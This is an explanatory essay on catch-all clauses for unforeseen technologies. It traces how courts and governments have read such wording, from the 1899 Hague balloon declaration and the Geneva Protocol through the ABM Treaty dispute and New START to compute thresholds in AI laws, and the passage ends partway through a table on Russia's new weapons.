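# Catch-all clauses for unforeseen technologies, from arms treaties to AI laws

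## What is a catch-all clause, and how do courts read one?

A catch-all clause is wording in a statute, treaty or regulation that extends a rule to things the rule does not list or measure, including things nobody has invented yet. Governments have put such clauses into arms treaties since at least 1899, later into export controls and drug laws, and most recently into laws and bills on artificial intelligence. Drafters of technical laws use them because a list of named things, though clear and easy to check, covers only what they knew about when they wrote it and becomes outdated as engineers and chemists produce new things. General wording stays useful for longer but leaves people unsure what it covers.

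Lawyers often use the example of the rule "No vehicles in the park." The Congressional Research Service (2018), which advises the US Congress, lists bicycles, baby strollers, golf carts and drones among the doubtful cases. A town council could replace "vehicles" with a list of cars, lorries and motorcycles. That would clearly allow strollers, but it would also allow later inventions such as the electric scooter. Adding "and anything similar" would probably ban the scooter, but it would again be unclear what else the rule covers.

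### The main forms of wording

Six devices recur in the laws and treaties that try to cover later technology, and most real laws combine two or three of them.

- A *similarity clause* covers whatever resembles a listed thing. The Hague declaration of 1899 against dropping explosives from balloons added "other new methods" of a similar nature, and American drug law reaches substances "substantially similar" to listed ones.
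- A *purpose clause* covers anything intended for a forbidden purpose, whatever it is made of. The US chemical weapons statute, as Sidhu (2025), in *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context*, summarises it, covers any chemical that can cause permanent harm unless the user intends a peaceful purpose.
- An *end-use control* is an export rule that depends on the buyer or the intended use, and not on the item's place on a list. A simple version would read: no one may export any item, listed or not, knowing that the buyer will use it in a missile.
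- A *threshold* is a number above which a rule applies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, imposed reporting duties for AI models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", in the wording that the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reproduces.
- An *updating power* lets an official or agency change a threshold or definition without a new law. The same order told the Department of Commerce to define the technical conditions and "thereafter update as needed on a regular basis".
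- A *designation power* lets an official bring one particular item under a rule by individual decision. Under the EU's AI Act the European Commission can decide that a model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the models the Act already regulates most closely.

A threshold by itself covers only what it measures. It belongs in the list because legislators often attach one of the other devices to it.

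### How judges narrow general words

Judges decide how far a broadly drafted clause reaches, and American judges have inherited doctrines that mostly narrow the meaning of general words.

The most important rule for reading catch-all clauses is *ejusdem generis*, Latin for "of the same kind". When general words follow a list, courts read them as covering only things of the same kind as the items listed. In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court illustrated the rule with a zoo sign that tells visitors not to pet, feed, yell or throw objects at the animals, "or otherwise disturb them". A visitor who eats lunch in front of a hungry gorilla may well disturb it but has still obeyed the sign, because everything on the list involves interacting directly with the animals and harassing them.

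Joseph Fischer entered the US Capitol during the riot of 6 January 2021, and prosecutors charged him under a 2002 statute. The first part of the statute punishes anyone who alters, destroys, mutilates or conceals a record or other object to keep it from an official proceeding. The second part punishes anyone who "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes" a proceeding. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the second part covers only interference with evidence and other things used in the proceeding, because on any wider reading Congress would have had little reason to list the specific acts in the first part. Congress had passed the law after the Enron accounting scandal exposed a gap in the treatment of people who shredded documents themselves, and the majority thought it peculiar that a clause written to close that gap should reach well beyond it.

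Of the two arguments, the Enron one is more worrying for anyone drafting with future technology in mind, because the events that prompt a law cannot include a later invention. However, the clause still covers some matters it does not list, and the U.S. Supreme Court gave forged evidence, witness testimony and intangible information as examples.

How a court reads a catch-all clause depends largely on which common feature the judge identifies in the accompanying list. *The Association Game* (Ziemnick, 2025) describes how hard judges find it to identify that feature and support it from the context, and reports some scholars' worry that policy preferences influence the choice. The maxims judges use to read such lists, which lawyers call canons, are presumptions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025), a statute's text and context can rebut them, and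 Congress can draft around them if it foresees the dispute.

Courts strike down some general wording as too vague. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, a criminal law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and give police and prosecutors a standard to apply. The Supreme Court treats the second requirement as more important, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025), and it tolerates more imprecision in civil laws than in criminal ones.

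The US Supreme Court first read the catch-all in the Armed Career Criminal Act narrowly, then struck it down. The Act lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for burglary, arson, extortion, crimes involving explosives, or any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk" of injury to others. In 2008 the Court held that drunk driving, though dangerous, was too unlike the listed crimes to count. In 2015, in *Johnson v. United States*, it struck down the whole clause as too vague, and by 2019 it had done the same to two related clauses.

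It is hard to get a law struck down entirely for vagueness, though. Courts presume that an Act of Congress is valid, and they are supposed to read it narrowly if that would cure the vagueness. A court may also find a law too vague only as applied to one defendant's case, as happened in a prosecution over a drug when scientists disagreed about whether it was similar to a banned one. The Congressional Research Service suggests that drafters can lower the risk of invalidation by requiring proof of the defendant's state of mind, because someone who knew the conduct was unlawful can hardly claim to have had no warning.

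In criminal cases, courts may also turn to the rule of lenity. If a statute remains ambiguous after a court has tried its other tools of interpretation, the court reads it in the defendant's favor. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1820 that this strict reading of penal laws was "perhaps not much less old than construction itself". The rule's force today is doubtful. Johnson (2025), in *Major-Questions Lenity*, writes that the Supreme Court broke with the strict tradition nearly a century ago. A commentary on SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the Court, calls the rule "in disarray" and traces the modern confusion to a 1974 case. But in a 2024 bribery case, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that lenity was really behind the decision, which the majority had explained on other grounds.

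Purpose clauses avoid the trouble with lists because they don't contain any, but courts narrow them too. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors charged a woman with using a chemical weapon after she put caustic substances on things her husband's lover was likely to touch. The statute's words covered her conduct on a plain reading, but the Supreme Court refused to apply them because that reading would have turned a law about war and terrorism into what the opinion, as Sidhu quotes it, called "a massive federal anti-poisoning regime".

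Agencies also have less freedom to apply old statutory terms to new products. Until 2024, American courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and added that a statute's meaning is fixed when it is enacted. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy ruled that the term "small electric motor" covered motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, and in 2011 a court upheld the ruling because the department's reading was reasonable. A court today would choose whichever reading it thought better. An agency can still use an express power to update a definition, but the exact wording of that power matters. Authority to change the number in a threshold may not allow an agency to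 switch to a different measurement once the old one has stopped being useful.

All of this is American law on interpreting statutes, and its strictest rules apply only to criminal ones. Governments that sign an arms treaty mostly interpret it for themselves, so an unclear clause is more likely to lead to a diplomatic dispute than a court ruling.

### The stolen aeroplane

The classic case on applying general words to a new machine is the U.S. Supreme Court's *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). A 1919 Act of Congress made it a federal crime to move a stolen motor vehicle across state lines. It defined "motor vehicle" as automobiles, trucks, wagons, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". The trial court sentenced McBoyle to three years in prison and a $2,000 fine for transporting an aeroplane, which he knew was stolen, from Ottawa, Illinois, to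 Guymon, Oklahoma.

Taken literally, the closing phrase fits an aeroplane fairly well, since an aeroplane propels itself and does not run on rails. In its 1930 decision in *McBoyle v. United States*, the federal appeals court concluded that the phrase included aeroplanes, motorboats and any similar self-propelled conveyance "of the same general class as an automobile and a motorcycle".

The Supreme Court reversed in a short opinion by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes. Holmes acknowledged that "vehicle" could by derivation mean a conveyance on land, water or air, and that Congress had sometimes used it that way, but in everyday speech it called up "the picture of a thing moving on land". The trucks, wagons and motorcycles on the list all run on the ground, and he read the general phrase after them as limited to similar things. He also noted that aeroplanes were well known in 1919, yet nobody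 had mentioned them in the congressional reports or debates, and that the wording followed earlier state laws on motor vehicles, none of which "can be supposed to leave the earth".

Holmes's final argument was about fairness. He conceded that thieves seldom read the statute before stealing, but said people should still get fair warning "in language that the common world will understand". In his view, a court should not extend a statute's words because the same policy seems to apply, or because it guesses that Congress would have chosen broader words "if the legislature had thought of it".

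Both courts asked what class of thing the list described. The appeals judges said self-propelled conveyances, and Holmes said things that run on land. The list alone does not determine the answer, which is the difficulty Ziemnick describes. One of Holmes's arguments would be weaker for a machine that nobody had imagined when the law was written. Everybody knew about airplanes in 1919, so Congress's silence about them suggests that it did not mean to cover them. Silence about an unimagined machine would not be evidence of what Congress meant. Holmes's argument from fair warning applies equally to known and unforeseen machines.

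Congress responded fourteen years later with *An Act To amend the Act of October 29, 1919* (1945), which added aircraft to the offence and defined them as "any contrivance now known or hereafter invented" for flight in the air. The definition depends on what the machine does and expressly includes later inventions, so judges do not have to guess whether those are covered. It covers drones as well as biplanes. Even if a statute's meaning is fixed at enactment, a definition written in 1945 can cover a machine built today if it describes the machine's function. The U.S. Code's *§2311. Definitions* (2019) contains the same definition word for word.

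The repair covered only aircraft. When Congress recodified its criminal law in 1948, the revisers changed the old phrase about vehicles to "designed for running on land but not on rails" to match Holmes's ruling, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The appeals court had thought in 1930 that motorboats were covered, but they stayed outside this offence until Congress added vessels in 2006.

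### Rules, standards and the ways a clause can fail

Legal theorists describe the drafter's problem as a choice between rules and standards. "Drive no faster than 90 kilometres an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analyses the choice as one about when to do the work of deciding what the law requires. A rule takes more work to write, because someone has to settle its content in advance. A standard takes more work later, for the people who must interpret it before they act and for the judge who must apply it to what they did. People are also more likely to behave as a rule prescribes when they can easily find out what it requires.

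New technology makes it harder to choose between rules and standards. Nobody can work out the right rule for a machine that does not exist, so a legislature that insists on rules must keep rewriting them. A standard postpones that work until the machine exists and the facts are known, but in the meantime firms have to guess what the law requires, and in a criminal case a court may resolve the doubt against the government. A list that ends with a catch-all is a compromise, with a rule for known things and a standard for the rest. A power to update the list keeps the rule and spreads the work of writing it over time.

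After technology changes, a clause can have one of four outcomes. It *held* if officials or courts applied it to the later technology. People *evaded* it if they designed or chose a product that did the same work but fell outside the rule. It was *narrowed* if a court, legislature or agency limited what it covered, as Holmes did in 1931. It *lapsed* if it expired, was repealed or struck down, or stayed on the books but no longer covered anything that mattered.

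Evasion requires someone to exploit a gap in the law deliberately. Bump stocks illustrate this. Federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock is an accessory that lets a semi-automatic rifle mimic a machine gun's rate of fire while the shooter keeps pushing the rifle forward with the other hand. It is a *successor technology*, one that does the same job as the regulated technology by different means. The federal firearms agency issued a rule classing bump stocks as machine guns. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), as Sidhu recounts, the Supreme Court held that they fell outside the statutory definition and that the agency had exceeded its authority.

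*Drift* occurs when a rule stops fitting because technology has changed, without anyone trying to evade it. A computer-speed threshold that only supercomputers exceed in one decade may cover office machines in the next. Drift can also make a rule too narrow, when better-designed products do the regulated work while staying below the threshold. An agency can correct drift by changing the threshold, but that does little to stop a designer from building just below the new one.

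### How AI laws measure their target

Laws aimed at the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, often called frontier models, mostly set their thresholds in *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. A single chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), so developers run many thousands of chips at once. Legislators like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, while nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists. But compute is only a proxy for capability, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that capability is itself a proxy for risk.

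Two techniques make compute a less reliable measure of a model's capability. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller body of specialised material and with far less compute than the original training. *Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can pass on much of the stronger model's ability at far lower cost. Distilling a model to stay under a legal threshold is evasion, but producing the same model because small models are cheaper to run is drift.

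## Did "similar nature" and "analogous" wording in early weapons treaties reach later weapons?

### The 1899 ban on bombing from balloons

In 1899 Tsar Nicholas II of Russia called a peace conference at The Hague, hoping to slow the European arms race. His government's programme included a ban on discharging projectiles or explosives "from balloons or by similar means", as translated in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*.

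Governments would give up little by accepting the ban, because the balloons of the day went wherever the wind took them. The Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026) reports that when the Austrians sent up paper balloons carrying explosives during the siege of Venice in 1849, some drifted back and blew up over the Austrian lines. But better aircraft were being developed, and Royse's legal history *Aerial Bombardment* (1928) lists several that the delegates could have known about: Alberto Santos-Dumont had flown a small motor-driven airship, Count Zeppelin was building a large one, and the US government had allotted Samuel Langley $50,000 for a man-carrying aeroplane.

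So the phrase about similar means mattered more than the word "balloons". The German military delegate, Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, wanted the phrase to cover only "new methods not yet invented and analogous to the use of balloons", and not weapons that armies already had. The sub-commission drafting the text agreed and inserted the word "new". Drafters rarely say so plainly that they are writing about machines that do not yet exist.

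The sub-commission first voted for a permanent ban. General den Beer Poortugael of the Netherlands supported it, saying that balloons might one day drop gas on troops. The Russian delegate, Colonel Gilinsky, thought armies already had enough ways of injuring each other. Captain Crozier of the United States objected to permanently banning a weapon that nobody had any experience using. He argued that bombs from a drifting balloon would hit bystanders as easily as soldiers and bring no military advantage, but that a steerable aircraft might confine the destruction to the places that decided a battle. He proposed limiting the ban to five years. Gilinsky asked for at least ten, then gave way so the vote would be unanimous.

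Royse concluded that the delegates banned bombing from the air because it did not yet work, and kept the ban short in case it soon did. Some delegates did worry about civilians, but the five-year limit fits Royse's reading better, because delegates concerned mainly with protecting civilians would have had little reason to let the ban expire.

The ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching* reproduces the final text, in which the parties gave up launching explosives or projectiles "from balloons, or by other new methods of a similar nature". The declaration bound them only in wars with one another, and it stopped applying for all parties as soon as any country outside it joined either side, a rule lawyers call an all-participation clause.

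The Dutch government keeps the official record of the treaty, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* lists 23 ratifications, including those of France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia. Britain is not listed. The database lists the United States only as a signatory, although American treaty collections record a ratification. The declaration ended on 4 September 1905 for all the states it bound.

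Russia and Japan were both parties to the ban when they went to war in 1904, and it expired the day before they signed their peace treaty. Neither bombed the other from the air, but this is little evidence about the clause. Royse found that both armies used only tethered balloons, for observation, and that a free balloon sent over the enemy would almost certainly have been captured.

### The 1907 renewal and the French alternative

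By the time of the second Hague conference in 1907, France had a working military airship and had carried out bombing trials. Belgium proposed renewing the declaration. Britain, which had a large navy and hardly any aircraft, supported the proposal and suggested that the renewal last until the end of a third peace conference. Most of the smaller states voted in favour. France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Russia voted against. Russia had proposed the ban eight years earlier, but its air programme had since grown to be the third largest in Europe, by Royse's estimate.

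France's delegates argued that the law should protect certain targets whatever the weapon. Louis Renault, one of them, said that an army could lawfully try to destroy an arsenal, but not a hospital, whether it used a cannon or attacked from a balloon. The conference accepted the point and added the words "by any means whatsoever" to Article 25 of its regulations on land warfare, which in its 1899 version had forbidden the attack or bombardment of undefended towns, villages and buildings.

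The conference therefore addressed the same problem in two ways. The renewed declaration banned a method of attack and any method that resembled it. Article 25's wording covers an aeroplane, a rocket or a drone without requiring a judgment about resemblance. But the article restricted far less than the declaration, because it left armies free to bomb any defended place.

Of the 44 states at the conference, 27 signed the declaration. By August 1914 it had 17 parties, counting the ratifications and accessions listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons*. Britain and the United States were the only great powers among them. Turkey and Austria-Hungary had signed without ratifying, and France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia had not signed. The ban was to end with the third conference, but the First World War prevented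 that conference from meeting, so the ban has never expired.

### Aeroplanes and the wars that followed

The drafting record suggests that "other new methods of a similar nature" covered aeroplanes. Schwarzhoff's amendment was meant to make the phrase cover future inventions, and the words describe a method, dropping things from the air, rather than a type of machine. The authoritative French text, printed in the FCDO's *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910), has "modes analogues nouveaux", or new analogous methods. Royse thought that the phrase covered both the aeroplane and the powered airship.

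There is also a respectable case that the wording did not cover every later aircraft. Under *ejusdem generis*, a reader has to decide what a later weapon must have in common with a balloon. An aeroplane qualifies if the common feature is attack from the air, but an accurate bomber does not if the feature is the inability to aim, which was Crozier's reason for accepting the ban. The word "new" also caused a small difficulty in 1907, because the Wright brothers had flown in 1903 and an aeroplane was no longer new if one counted from the date of the renewal. The preamble resolves this fairly well, since it states that the parties wished to renew the declaration of 1899.

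The meaning of "similar nature" did not have to be settled in the first war in which the question arose, because neither declaration was binding between the two sides. Italy invaded Ottoman Libya in 1911, and its airmen dropped bombs from aeroplanes that November. In March 1912 a newspaper reported that a bomb from an Italian airship had landed in a street in Zanzour, west of Tripoli, killing four noncombatants and wounding ten more. *The Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey*, an editorial comment in the *American Journal of International Law*, considered whether this was legal. It found that the first declaration had expired in 1905 and that Italy had not signed the second. Turkey had signed the second, but the all-participation clause released it in a war against Italy.

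The comment did find a limit in Article 25. The conference had added the new words, according to the comment, expressly to stop bombardment of undefended places from balloons. Italy and Turkey had both signed the regulations, and the comment treated their signatures as binding, although neither had ratified the 1907 version. On this view, Italy could freely bomb Turkish troops from the air, but not an undefended town.

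The declaration's wording was still as broad in 1914 as in 1899, but it again bound nobody in the First World War because Germany, France and Russia, which had bombers, had declined to accept it. German aircraft bombed Antwerp in the first month of the war and Paris on 30 August 1914. Royse counts 12 airship raids and 19 aeroplane raids on London, which killed 670 people, and 1,413 deaths from air raids across England.

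Article 25 did cover the bombers, but it did not prevent much either. Its weak point was the word "undefended". Royse observes that most of the French towns under attack held troops or military stores, so it was hard to call them undefended, even though the raids killed mainly civilians and often had no particular military target. London, too, had anti-aircraft guns around it. The French wording had removed all doubt about whether the weapon was covered, so the argument moved to the target, where an attacker could nearly always find an excuse. Even a better definition might not have helped, since the chief of the German naval staff hoped that raids would break the morale of a population he thought was already anxious.

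Later governments mostly treated the declaration as obsolete. The US Army's field manual of 1940 printed it but described it as having "comparatively slight value", because only two great powers had ratified it and Article 25 had largely the same effect. The manual added that the declaration did not restrict modern military aircraft from attacking armed forces or defended places. In May 1942 the War Department announced that the declaration was not binding and that American forces would not observe it. The manual's position rests mainly on which states had joined the declaration, although it could be taken as a narrow reading of the wording.

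Ethiopia acceded to the declaration on 2 August 1935, two months before Italy invaded, but Italy had never joined. The Lieber Institute article says that the declaration's terms have never operated, because the conflicts since 1907 have involved countries outside it. The Dutch Treaty Database suggests at least one exception, since it lists both India and Pakistan as parties by succession from their independence in 1947. They fought each other in 1965, with no other belligerent, and both air forces dropped bombs. If the clause covers aeroplanes and had not already lapsed through disuse, the declaration formally applied to that war, and both countries violated it, apparently without considering it.

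Balloons have since returned to war. Ukraine has sent balloons with satellite-guided triggers, carrying explosives or drones, against targets in Russia. Neither country is a party to the declaration. The United States and China are parties and have not formally withdrawn, so the ban could in theory apply to a war between them if nobody else took part. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual already lists the declaration among documents of mainly historical value, but that does not end the treaty. Colonel Ted Richard, a US military lawyer who wrote the Lieber Institute article, recommends that Washington use the withdrawal procedure.

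### The Geneva Protocol and tear gas

Another of the 1899 Hague declarations banned projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gases. It had no catch-all clause. In April 1915, the German army attacked at Ypres with chlorine released from cylinders on the ground, which were not projectiles. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 covers gas however it is delivered, condemning the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices".

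The drafters took this formula from earlier treaties. Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) traces similar language through a Washington treaty of 1922, which France blocked for reasons unrelated to gas, to a convention that five Central American states signed in 1923. According to The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026), the passage defined chemical weapons as people then understood them. If it had covered only those weapons, it would soon have become outdated, because German chemists discovered the first nerve agent, tabun, in 1936. Nerve agents are far deadlier than anything used in the First World War and attack the body differently, yet governments have readily treated them as covered. When UN investigators found in 1984 that Iranian soldiers had been exposed to mustard agent and tabun, the Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons as a breach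 of the protocol.

The similarity clause therefore covered later lethal agents, but no change to its wording would have stopped Iraq or Italy from using chemical weapons. Iraq had been a party since 1931 and used the later agents anyway. Italy, also a party, had sprayed mustard agent from aircraft in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936.

The wording did cause disputes over milder chemicals. American forces in Vietnam used tear gas against enemy fighters and sprayed herbicides on forests and crops. In 1966 Hungary charged at the United Nations that the Geneva Protocol prohibited both. The United States was not then a party, but President Roosevelt had said that it would respect the protocol's obligations. According to NTI's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the United States replied that the protocol did not apply to non-toxic gases or herbicides.

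Part of the difficulty was that the protocol's two equally authentic texts differ slightly. The English text bans asphyxiating, poisonous "or other" gases, which on its face means any gas at all. The French text says "ou similaires" ("or similar"), so a gas must resemble the asphyxiating and poisonous kinds. Whether tear gas does depends on which properties are compared. It irritates the eyes and lungs as some war gases do, but in the open air it seldom kills, and police forces use it on their own citizens. A judge applying *ejusdem generis* to the English text would probably give it the same meaning as the French, and would then still have to decide whether tear gas is similar enough to be banned.

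Governments were inconsistent about whether the protocol covered tear gas. In 1930 Britain told a League of Nations disarmament commission that it read the protocol as covering tear gas, and France agreed. In 1970 the British government announced that the protocol did not cover CS, the tear gas it was by then using in Northern Ireland, because CS was much less harmful than the tear gases of 1930. A similarity clause can exclude later products as well as cover them, because making a new substance milder also makes it less similar.

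Supporters of the wide reading argued on practical grounds that soldiers under a cloud of gas cannot easily tell what is in it and may reply with something worse. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly sided with them by 80 votes to 3, with 36 abstentions. Its resolution declared that the protocol embodied a rule against any chemical agent of warfare, whether gas, liquid or solid, used for its direct toxic effects on people, animals or plants. Under this wording, an agent's effect mattered rather than its resemblance to other agents, and the mention of plants brought in herbicides. But such a resolution can't bind states, and the United States, Australia and Portugal voted against it. The 36 abstentions also make it hard to claim that all states already read the protocol this way.

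When the United States ratified the protocol in 1975, President Ford's administration still maintained that the text covered neither tear gas nor herbicides, but gave up most uses of them as a matter of national policy. An executive order that April renounced the first use of herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation in and around American bases. It also renounced the first use of riot-control agents, except defensively to save lives, such as when rescuing downed aircrew or when an enemy used civilians as a screen. Under the American reading, a later president could change that policy without breaking the protocol. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention later dealt with riot-control agents expressly. The old formula survives in Article 8 of the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which makes it a war crime to employ such gases "and all analogous liquids, materials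 or devices" (OPCW, 2015).

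## Did treaty clauses on future missile systems restrain the systems that came?

The Hague declarations tried to cover unknown weapons that resembled balloons. American and Soviet negotiators took a different approach in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against long-range nuclear missiles. They defined these systems by their purpose and agreed to discuss any that worked on new principles. De Tar (1988) explains in *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement* that peace was thought to depend on each country being able to retaliate after a surprise attack. A country with an effective defence might believe it could strike first and survive. The treaty therefore banned nationwide defences and allowed each side one small system around its capital and another at a missile field.

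### The wording of 1972

Article II of the ABM Treaty defined an ABM system by its purpose, as one meant "to counter strategic ballistic missiles" or their parts in flight, and described such systems as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In Article V, reprinted in The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts* (1985), each side agreed not to "develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Each country could develop and test fixed land-based systems, but Article III allowed it to deploy only interceptors, launchers and radars, and only at the permitted sites.

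Agreed Statement D, a note attached to the treaty, covered future systems "based on other physical principles", which in practice meant lasers and particle beams. If such systems appeared, with components that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars, "specific limitations on such systems and their components would be subject to discussion" and agreement between the parties.

American records of the talks show how the negotiators arrived at this wording. President Nixon had told his delegation to seek a ban on all mobile ABM systems, whatever their technology, but to preserve the right to test lasers at fixed sites, because the United States was secretly trying to build one. The first American draft listed interceptors, launchers, radars and "other devices to perform the functions of these components". The Soviet delegation preferred "ABM systems and their components". In September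 1971 the American negotiator Sidney Graybeal asked his counterpart, Viktor Karpov, whether this meant "any type of present or future components", and Karpov agreed that it did.

That December a Soviet negotiator proposed linking the definition to the list of components with "namely" or "consisting of". Raymond Garthoff, for the Americans, suggested "currently consisting of", because both sides recognised that there could be future systems. The Soviet negotiators accepted the change a day later and confided that some of their colleagues had strongly objected.

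### The broad and narrow readings

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which explored lasers and other weapons in orbit. Until then, the American and Soviet governments had both treated tests of such weapons in space as illegal under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said in a television interview that the treaty allowed them. Moscow, several allies and many members of Congress protested. Within days Secretary of State George Shultz said that the new reading was fully justified, but that SDI tests would keep to the old one for the time being.

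Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued for what became known as the broad reading. He held that Article II was ambiguous and that its list of components could be part of the definition of an "ABM system". The term would then cover only systems made of interceptors, launchers and radars, so Article V would not apply to a laser in orbit. Only Statement D would apply, and it restricted deployment but not testing. Sofaer also argued that the older reading made Statement D redundant, since Article III would already have banned the deployment of future systems. His supporters added that a clause about systems "created in the future" implied that the parties were free to create them.

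Defenders of the narrow reading, who included every senior American negotiator except Paul Nitze, relied first on the word "currently". They argued that the list of what systems currently consist of describes the technology of the day, and that the definition is the statement of purpose before it. They pointed out that Statement D itself calls the future devices "ABM systems" and "components", as Article V does. It also opens by referring to Article III, which concerns fixed sites, where both countries could lawfully create and test new devices. To the objection that their reading made Statement D redundant, they replied that the negotiators had settled it before they finished Article III. The statement also had a separate effect, because it covered only devices "capable of substituting for" the old components and so left both sides free to use new technology that merely assisted those components.

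The narrow reading fits the text much better, but Sofaer's redundancy argument was respectable, and an argument of the same kind had persuaded the Supreme Court in *Fischer*. Article II was already broad enough to cover lasers. By adding a separate provision for future technology, the drafters made it possible to argue that the general provisions covered only the technology of 1972. The word "currently" was also a weak safeguard compared with "now known or hereafter invented", the phrase Congress had used for aircraft in 1945.

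In 1987 Senator Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, published a review of the evidence on the ABM Treaty's meaning. He found the evidence for the traditional reading "compelling beyond a reasonable doubt", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Constitutional drama. Washington's wrangle over the meaning of the ABM Treaty*. Part of the review covered what the Nixon administration told the Senate in 1972, before the Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, answering a question about lasers, wrote that the treaty prohibited developing or testing space-based systems. Senator James Buckley voted against the treaty partly because it would ban a laser in space.

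Sofaer at first claimed that the Senate record supported the broad reading, then withdrew the claim and blamed young lawyers on his staff. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* reported that by May 1987 he was calling the broad reading "fully justified by the treaty text and its negotiating history", though he conceded that some of Nixon's officials had implied otherwise to the Senate. He now argued that a president need not follow every explanation an earlier administration gave to senators. This argument alarmed many senators more than the question of lasers did, because it would have weakened their constitutional power over treaties.

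Both men also cited the secret negotiating record. Sofaer suggested that Karpov might have meant only better interceptors and radars when he agreed to "future components". A senator writing in The New York Review of Books thought that this use of the record had "resolved nothing". The two governments' conduct after 1972 is better evidence, since neither had yet heard of the broad reading. In 1976, during talks on another treaty, Karpov said that the word "currently" suited the ABM Treaty because that treaty had no end date. In June 1985, four months before McFarlane's interview, the chief of the Soviet General Staff wrote in *Pravda* that all the treaty's provisions applied to laser and beam weapons.

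### How the dispute ended

Congress settled the practical question through its control of spending. In late 1987 it barred SDI tests that went beyond the traditional, narrow reading of the treaty, and it renewed the restriction in the following years. At their summit that December, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, reached an informal understanding on SDI that *SDI and the Lawyers* describes as important. It committed both countries to observe the treaty "as signed in 1972", a phrase each could read in its own way. The first President Bush kept the broad reading as official policy. In July 1993 the Clinton administration told the Senate that it would adhere to the narrow reading (Malamud 1993, *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation*).

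The broad reading would have achieved less than its supporters hoped. SDI's managers planned to deploy orbiting rockets first, which would destroy missiles by colliding with them. These were interceptor missiles, so Article V banned them on either reading. A statement in the Congressional Record, *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, objected that the broad reading allowed testing but not deployment, when only deployment would protect anyone.

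The definition therefore held until the treaty ended. From 1972 the United States planned its tests to comply with the narrow reading as it understood it, and no administration used the broad reading to put a laser weapon in space. It is harder to judge how much the wording contributed to this restraint, because beam weapons were also far from ready.

President George W. Bush invoked the treaty's withdrawal clause in December 2001, giving six months' notice, and the treaty lapsed in June 2002. He said it stopped the United States from defending itself against missiles launched by terrorists or hostile smaller states. His administration then installed interceptor missiles in silos in Alaska and California. They were much better than the interceptors of 1972 but plainly the same kind of weapon. The treaty's ordinary ban on nationwide defences had been the obstacle to deploying them, not its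 catch-all wording.

### New START and Russia's new weapons

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It covered intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers, but did not define "strategic offensive arms". According to the U.S. Senate's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), the treaty listed the existing types of each weapon and defined the three categories to include modernised replacements, so a new ICBM would count automatically.

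Article V required only consultation about a weapon outside the three categories. Under the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, a party that believed "a new kind of strategic offensive arm is emerging" had the right to raise the question in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a joint body. The other party then had to try to resolve the matter there, but it did not have to delay deployment in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) notes that the treaty did not specify how the parties would resolve such a question, or whether they had to agree before a weapon counted under the treaty.

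A weak clause suited the Americans at the time because they were interested in long-range weapons with non-nuclear warheads. They stated during the negotiations that they would not regard such weapons as "new kinds" unless the weapons met the treaty's existing definitions.

In March 2018 President Putin announced several new Russian weapons, and the treaty affected them very differently.

| Weapon | What it is | Position under New START |
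|---|---|---|
| Sarmat | Large ICBM with multiple warheads | Covered as a new type of ICBM |
| Avangard | Glider that a ballistic missile lifts to high speed and releases | Counted through the missile that carries it |
| Poseidon | Nuclear-powered underwater drone | Outside all three categories |
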